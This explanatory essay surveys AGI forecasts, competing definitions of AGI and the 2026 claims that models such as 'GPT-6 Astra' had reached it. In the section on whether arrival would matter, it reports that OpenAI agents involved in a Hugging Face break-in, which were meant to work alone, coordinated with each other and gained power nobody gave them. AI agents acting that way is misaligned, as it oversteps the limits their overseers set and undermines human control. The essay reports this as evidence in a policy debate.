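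Alexander suspected that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as six years for something hard but not impossible, and would pick the same number in 2016 or 2022. If everyone answered this way, all the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median milestone moved three years later, so he concluded that the experts were about halfway between predicting a real date and repeating the same number of years out of habit.

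The experts' forecasts for mathematics have since proved further off. In 2016 they expected that in 2051 AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90. The same experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. If even a few of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 hold up, that forecast will have been 40 years too late.

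The experts were too optimistic about some things that children can do. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, and it had done neither when Alexander was writing. These errors fit the systems' jagged profiles. They also make it risky to judge the experts' forecast for "every task" by how well they predicted essays or poker, since HLMI arrives only when AI can also do the tasks it takes longest to master.

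Scorers do not always agree about whether a milestone has happened. One milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In *Atari early* (April 2020), AI Impacts judged that DeepMind's Agent57 had probably done this, since it had beaten a standard human score on all 57 games in a common benchmark. Survey respondents had given the milestone even odds of happening by 2021 or by 2026, depending on how the question was asked, so it was early either way. Three years later, Alexander's list marked what appears to be the same milestone, worded slightly differently, as not yet reached.

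### Why the dates have moved

The forecast date for AGI may change because forecasters have learned something, because the definition has changed, or because different people made the forecast. Newspaper reporters tend to assume that forecasters have learned something.

A changed definition can make experts seem more pessimistic even as AI advances. Müller and Bostrom's survey defined HLMI as AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and its respondents expected it by 2040. Grace's 2016 survey defined it as AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its respondents expected it by 2061. The dates alone suggest that researchers pushed back their forecast by 21 years in about three years, a period in which AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Grace and colleagues expected the looser definition to produce earlier dates. The surveys also reached different groups,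 so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21-year difference came from the wording.

Forecasts can differ just as much between respondents who are asked the same question. In the 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference where they recruited respondents affected every forecast. Respondents at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty, so the choice of venue could move a survey's AGI forecast by years.

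The best evidence that experts have really changed their minds is that their forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from more conferences and journals in 2023, but where they checked, researchers from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to everyone else. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which seems to be the best explanation for the change.

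Yet the same survey shows that people connect such news only loosely to particular predictions. The dates for the 32 milestones came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents may have decided that progress would speed up after those milestones. They may also have had no detailed route to HLMI in mind, in which case their answers partly reflected how impressed they were with AI that autumn.

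Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. Forecast dates have moved closer under several definitions at once, which would be unlikely if only the wording had changed. People with similar training in the same organisation also reach very different conclusions from the same data.

AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% answered "A lot", although the dates researchers gave ranged from the next few years to well beyond the end of the century.

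## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether the goalposts moved

While forecasters argued about whether AGI was a few years or a few decades away, other people announced that it was already here. They made the claim for GPT-4 in 2023, for o3 in 2025 and for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The claim's meaning depends on how they defined AGI, and some of them never gave a definition.

### GPT-4 and o3

Microsoft researchers made one of the first claims in 2023, when they said GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line*. They took their idea of intelligence from a statement signed by 52 psychologists in the 1990s, which included reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. GPT-4 planned badly and kept nothing it learned after training, so the researchers called it an early and incomplete version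 of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that people mostly agreed about what GPT-4 could do but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence, which more experiments with GPT-4 could not have settled.

That October, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus quotes their statement that leading language models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as people could pose the task in ordinary language and measure the result. Marcus and Davis replied with tasks the models still got wrong, such as writing a biography without making things up, or playing chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves.

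The biography is the better example because any careful student could write one. Hardly anyone plays chess like a grandmaster, although a beginner can learn to avoid illegal moves. The claim's two conditions also matter, because developers can train a model on almost anything with a measurable result. A claim limited to such tasks leaves out many of the tasks at which the models were most likely to fail, such as calming an angry customer.

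Another argument for calling GPT-4 AGI compares it with a random person instead of an expert. According to this argument, GPT-4 did at least as well as a random adult who knew the language on most tasks that can be set, completed and marked entirely in writing. It could not write a consistent series of novels or run a large engineering project, but most people could not either. One AI safety researcher who made this argument thought he might have been perfectly happy with this definition of AGI in 2014, so he would be moving the goalposts if he rejected it now.

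This argument is fairly convincing for single tasks but much less so for jobs. A random adult hired as a bookkeeper can usually do the job after some months of training, whereas GPT-4 kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Mollick called the model a "jagged AGI". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that neither claim was crazy, but that both revealed more about the term "AGI" than about o3.

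To avoid arguing over o3's details, they imagined a much more competent model of the same design. Language models are mediocre chess players, but this one would be superhuman because it could download and run a chess program. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a skill from experience without further training, and they expected it to fail badly at many real tasks.

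The chess example raises a problem for any definition that counts tasks. Using a tool should probably count as ability, as it does for an accountant who uses a spreadsheet. But then a system with internet access gains every skill for which someone has written a good program, so the number of tasks it passes partly measures what software is available to download.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

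Months before Astra came out, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman suggested 5 to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable.

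Founding a billion-dollar company is both too hard and too easy as a test of general intelligence. Almost no human has done it, yet a simple app might briefly reach that value because investors got excited about it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists beforehand that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Live Science quotes him predicting that people would eventually date AGI's creation to about this time, and adding that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. By then, no money under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on such a claim.

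Three days later, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared the post and said that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He accepted any of the three models as the starting point, which suggests that he had no particular test in mind.

Marcus complained of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since his post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. (An earlier post, which he deleted, said 300,000.) Someone with a financial incentive can still be right, but he needs to give other people something to check, and Huang's post didn't even mention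 the billion-dollar company.

The consulting firm Forrester did give a definition. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages, called competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent, and treats Astra's release as the start of the first. At that stage, an AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision" on related tasks that take days. It therefore lacks the two things Goertzel and Pennachin most wanted, which were self-control and the ability to solve many kinds of problem.

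### What investors seemed to think

Stock prices are a poor guide to whether Huang was right. Roytburg reports that on the first trading day after his post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave's, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told her that real (after-inflation) interest rates would be a clearer signal. When people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates go up. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates.

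This also explains how AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall. If a company will earn $10 a share every year forever, a share is worth $200 when the interest rate is 5% and $100 when it is 10%. If AGI raised the rate from 5% to 10%, it would also have to double the company's profits to keep the share price the same.

Real rates had risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributed part of the rise to spending on data centres. But Astra had added little to the rise, and he cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of how yields on long-term US government bonds moved when companies released major models. The average drop was over 0.1 percentage points, and yields took weeks to recover. Halperin thought this suggested that the releases had disappointed investors.

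Investors may instead have been frightened. Roytburg also mentions that risks from AI could drive them into government bonds, which would push yields down as well. In any case, bond prices reflect expected growth, so they are much more relevant to Karnofsky's transformative AI than to AGI in Chollet's sense. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person but cost too much to employ would hardly affect bond prices.

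### Astra against older tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which is connected with the AGI conferences that helped to spread the term, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It also admitted that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

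The list goes back to the Turing test and includes the coffee, student and employment tests. For the Turing test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Using older evidence is reasonable for most abilities, because newer models rarely get worse at them. Passing as human may be an exception, since developers train their assistants to say they are AI.

The society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it originates something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The test made sense when programmers wrote every rule. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network produces even a simple email, so almost any output might now pass.

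Astra did well on several modern tests but was far from perfect at office work. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a sequence of steps from start to finish. That score is hard to reconcile with the high autonomy that OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

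Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The society was careful to note that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, while Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The announcement suggests how far OpenAI's research had got, but Astra does not deserve credit for producing the proof.

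The best evidence of Astra's general learning ability was probably its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features. But Toby Walsh, who surveyed experts about automation in 2017, told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark's games measure only "a very specific part of AGI". He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

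### Ten tasks and a bet

The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the terms in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, and divided the tasks by the sort of person who can do them.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
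|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; answer similar questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
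| The best people in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense.

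A panel of judges will decide. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to each task using modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, which avoids the problem that has held up the Metaculus question.

Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. This is a much weaker claim than that a system with fewer than eight is not AGI. An ordinary adult would score about four. A system that completed every task except the three that require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel would score seven and fail.

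People have since used the list as if it defined AGI. Roytburg writes that Marcus and Brundage created it to make "well-educated adult" more tangible, and that such an adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But she seems to have in mind a definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published ten months after the bet. Very few well-educated adults can write such a screenplay, either. Business Today also calls the list a definition of AGI, and reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of its criteria.

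Marcus may be right about the count, although the report does not name the tasks he meant. The most likely ones are learning new games and converting proofs. If Astra can reliably convert proofs, it can do one of the four hardest tasks on the list, though no one has yet shown that it can reliably do some of the easiest. To pass the formal test, however, an AI has to convert every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

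Halperin also thought that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI by this sort of standard. He gave an AI a more ordinary task than any of the ten, which was to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He used GPT-5.6, so his complaint does not directly apply to Astra.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think that AGI has arrived often accuse the doubters of changing the meaning of the word. The argument, as some of them made it in late 2025, has four steps:

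1. Around 2010, the people who used the term AGI agreed on what it meant.
2. That meaning was clear enough to test.
3. Today's systems meet it.
4. So anyone who denies that AGI exists has changed the meaning.

The first step is false as it stands. By 2014 researchers had at least half a dozen definitions, and Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their 2007 preface that the term meant different things to different researchers. The second step is true of only some of those definitions. Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score, and a "variety of complex problems" could mean almost anything, but making coffee is a task that a robot can clearly pass or fail.

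The clearest testable early definition was probably the version of Nilsson's that called for one machine that could learn any job people do. No system has met it. An AI agent without a body can't clean a hotel room, and it struggles even with desk jobs that take a person six months to learn well.

Someone defending the argument can answer that AGI was meant to require generality, not expertise in every job. People are general because they can play chess, talk about it, and then move on to philosophy. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a language model can at least discuss both subjects. On this view, a machine that did every job better than a specialist would be far beyond human, and doubters who require this have confused AGI with superintelligence.

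Early researchers adopted the term AGI to separate their work from narrow AI, and none of them would have called GPT-4 narrow. The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore fair against anyone who once used AGI to mean "not narrow" and now demands a machine that can replace an entire office, but not against people who always meant a machine that could do a human worker's job. Critics who insist on physical skills did not invent that requirement in response to chatbots. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

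The fourth step would not follow even if the first three were true. Someone might keep the old meaning and disagree about what a system can do. The usual meaning of a word can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people used the term in 2010, and 80 of them meant "not narrow". If 10,000 people use it now and 9,000 of them mean "able to do any job", the goalposts seem to have moved, even if all of the original 80 still mean "not narrow".

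### When a test deserves to be changed

Some people did change their standards, perhaps with good reason. A test usually stands in for something harder to measure. In 2003, a short program by Sanghi and Dowe scored close to the human average on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Anyone who had treated an IQ score as proof of general intelligence therefore needed better evidence.

If a test turns out to be easier to pass without general intelligence than someone had thought, she should be less confident that a system that passed it has general intelligence. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a system has general intelligence, that a general system would always pass the test, and that any other system would have a 10% chance of passing. If the system passes, she should raise her estimate to about 71%. If she then learns that systems without general intelligence pass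 half the time, she should lower it to about 33%.

That big drop is legitimate, but 33% is still more than the 20% she started with, so she can't treat the pass as worthless. If systems keep passing different tests and she completely explains away each result, she is no longer learning from the evidence.

To revise a test fairly, critics should therefore identify the ability the system lacked and explain how the system passed without it. Anyone could read the IQ program's code and see that it matched stock questions to fixed rules. The objection "It is only statistics" does not explain much, because it would apply equally to a system that did every job on earth.

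It also helps to say beforehand what would change one's mind, as Marcus did in 2023 and 2024. He insists that his goalposts have not moved. His basic definition hasn't changed, but his 2023 examples included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, while the 2024 bet left out physical tasks and drew partly on a set of criteria for matching leading humans. If he now defines AGI by the bet's ten tasks, as Business Today reports, he has raised his standard.

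He is right that other people have lowered the standard for AGI. His essay lists definitions based on profits or paid work instead of flexible thought. He points out that if $100 billion in profit were enough, Apple's iPhone would have achieved AGI long ago. He also objects to essays that discuss the consequences of AGI without saying what it is, including one by Altman. People have both raised and lowered the standard, and those who lowered it often had a product to sell.

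Some safety writers had a different reason for setting the bar high. They cared about the point at which AI could drive technological progress by itself, including progress towards superintelligence, because history would then move at the speed of machines. GPT-4 may have been as capable as a random person at written tasks, but it was nowhere near that point. The point deserves a name, but it is less clear that the name should be AGI, since researchers had already been using that term mainly to distinguish their work from narrow AI.

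### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they do better than a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Position on a scale of capability, as in Google DeepMind's levels | Not AGI |
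| A profile of mental abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' list | Not AGI |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without data on jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too empty to use | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and judged them all, and acknowledges that others would need to repeat the exercise. The evidence has also dated quickly. The evidence on learning efficiency included a contest entry that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark the best models have since nearly mastered. That verdict would be much closer now, though still not a certain "yes".

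The verdicts in the table are not equally useful for every decision. For an employer who wants to know whether an AI can take over a job, a verdict based on many separate tasks is nearly useless, but a score of zero for long-term memory is important. Definitions conflict partly because people use them for different decisions.

Aguilera Briones also stresses that whoever defines AGI decides when someone can announce it, and that these announcements can affect share prices and regulation. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a clear example. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks the result and who may change it. These are good questions for a regulator, though the answers would not show whether a particular machine can learn.

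### Whether to keep the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that it was time to stop using the term "AGI". She calls it a "fuzzy cloud", a set of related ideas with no precise definition. The vagueness did little harm while every real system was far from meeting any of the proposed definitions. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

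AI systems did not improve smoothly. Toner thinks the best systems now exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Three people can discuss AGI without noticing that one means o3 with a web browser, another means an AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain. In her view, the term stopped being useful in 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI was not. People then began to speak of "general-purpose AI" as if it were different from AGI.

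Her argument explains why the word now causes so much confusion, but it doesn't show that the idea behind it was empty. A family driving to Chicago from a thousand miles away needs only the name of the city. In the suburbs, one passenger may say they have arrived while another wants to keep going to the lake. They now need an address, but they were right to call it a trip to Chicago, and they are much closer than when they started.

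Marcus thinks the meaning has been clear enough all along. In May 2023 he proposed that AGI is a flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Goertzel, Legg and Voss approved the wording. Marcus applies the same standard in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He accepts that a general intelligence would do well on benchmarks, but denies that this proves a system that does well on them is generally intelligent, since flexibility, generality and reliability still seem to be missing.

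The approval of Goertzel, Legg and Voss is weaker evidence than it looks. "Comparable to human intelligence" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with how much training, so people with quite different standards can accept it. Six months later, Legg co-authored the Google DeepMind paper that rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", although the paper reserved the more usual sense of AGI for a higher level. Marcus had agreed with Legg on the wording but saw no justification for saying that the technology of that year had achieved general intelligence.

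### Whether arrival would matter

Narayanan and Kapoor are less interested in repairing the word because they deny that AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked at its first test and soon changed the war and world politics. They expect that no level of AI ability will stand out as the crucial one, and that the economic effects will take decades because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work.

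They sort definitions into three kinds and reject each for practical use:

- Some refer to effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most paid work. These effects depend on laws and employers as well as on the AI, so nobody can test for them in a laboratory.
- Others refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes. Researchers cannot easily observe this, and systems keep passing the behavioural tests that are supposed to reveal it.
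- Most refer to behaviour in controlled tests. Developers then improve the test scores without necessarily making the system useful.

They conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing its effects on the world, and that declaring it would have no implications for businesses. The second claim was not quite true while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an AGI clause, but it is closer to the truth now. OpenAI's handling of Astra also supports their view on safety, because it depended on a cyber threshold.

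Their treatment of danger is less convincing. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which people give it by letting it act. They argue that we can choose to keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes. But OpenAI had meant the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in to work alone, and they found a way to work together, gaining power nobody had chosen to give them. People can build stronger barriers, but how strong those must be depends on how capable the AI is.

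### More specific terms

Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" either to predict an abrupt change in the world or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first use, she recommends naming the ability that would cause the change. The first five terms below come from her essay. The sixth comes from others who wanted a term for the point at which a failure could be irreversible.

| Term | Question it would help to settle | What it would leave open |
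|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Could AI start improving itself without human researchers? | Whether it can do other kinds of work |
| AI as adaptable as people | Could workers who lose their jobs still move into new ones that AI can't learn? | How soon employers would use it |
| Self-sufficient AI | Could AI survive without people to supply energy and chips? | Whether it would want to |
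| Conscious AI, or AI that otherwise deserves moral concern | Do people owe it anything? | What it can do |
| Superintelligence | Is there still a great deal of progress to come? | Exactly how far above human level it has to be |
| AI that could destroy humanity | Would people get a second chance after a serious mistake? | Whether the AI could survive afterwards |

These capabilities could arrive at different times. An AI that still depended on human engineers to keep the power on might help to release a disease that killed everyone, so a government that watched only for self-sufficiency would act too late. An automated AI researcher might appear years before an AI that could destroy humanity or sustain itself. The AI Futures Project has already switched to forecasting a specific capability, an automated coder.

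The narrower terms still need definitions. "Fully automated" could mean that AI does the research without any help, or that people would add too little to be worth employing. "As adaptable as people" again raises the question of which people. But the disagreements would be smaller, and researchers could look for specific evidence, such as how much a laboratory's work slows when its human staff take a month off.

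Toner considers "superintelligence" a useful term because superintelligence is still far enough away to indicate a direction, as AGI was 20 years ago. If she is right about why "AGI" stopped being useful, "superintelligence" will probably stop being useful too once AI is far better than every human at half of all fields and worse than a child at a few others.

Cotra worries that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose people's attention, and that people interpret them very differently. Toner therefore also suggests describing vivid events that people could hardly disagree about, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Describing such events is a good way to find out what somebody expects, but the events would be a terrible trigger for safety rules, because the machines those rules were meant to cover would already have been running for some time.
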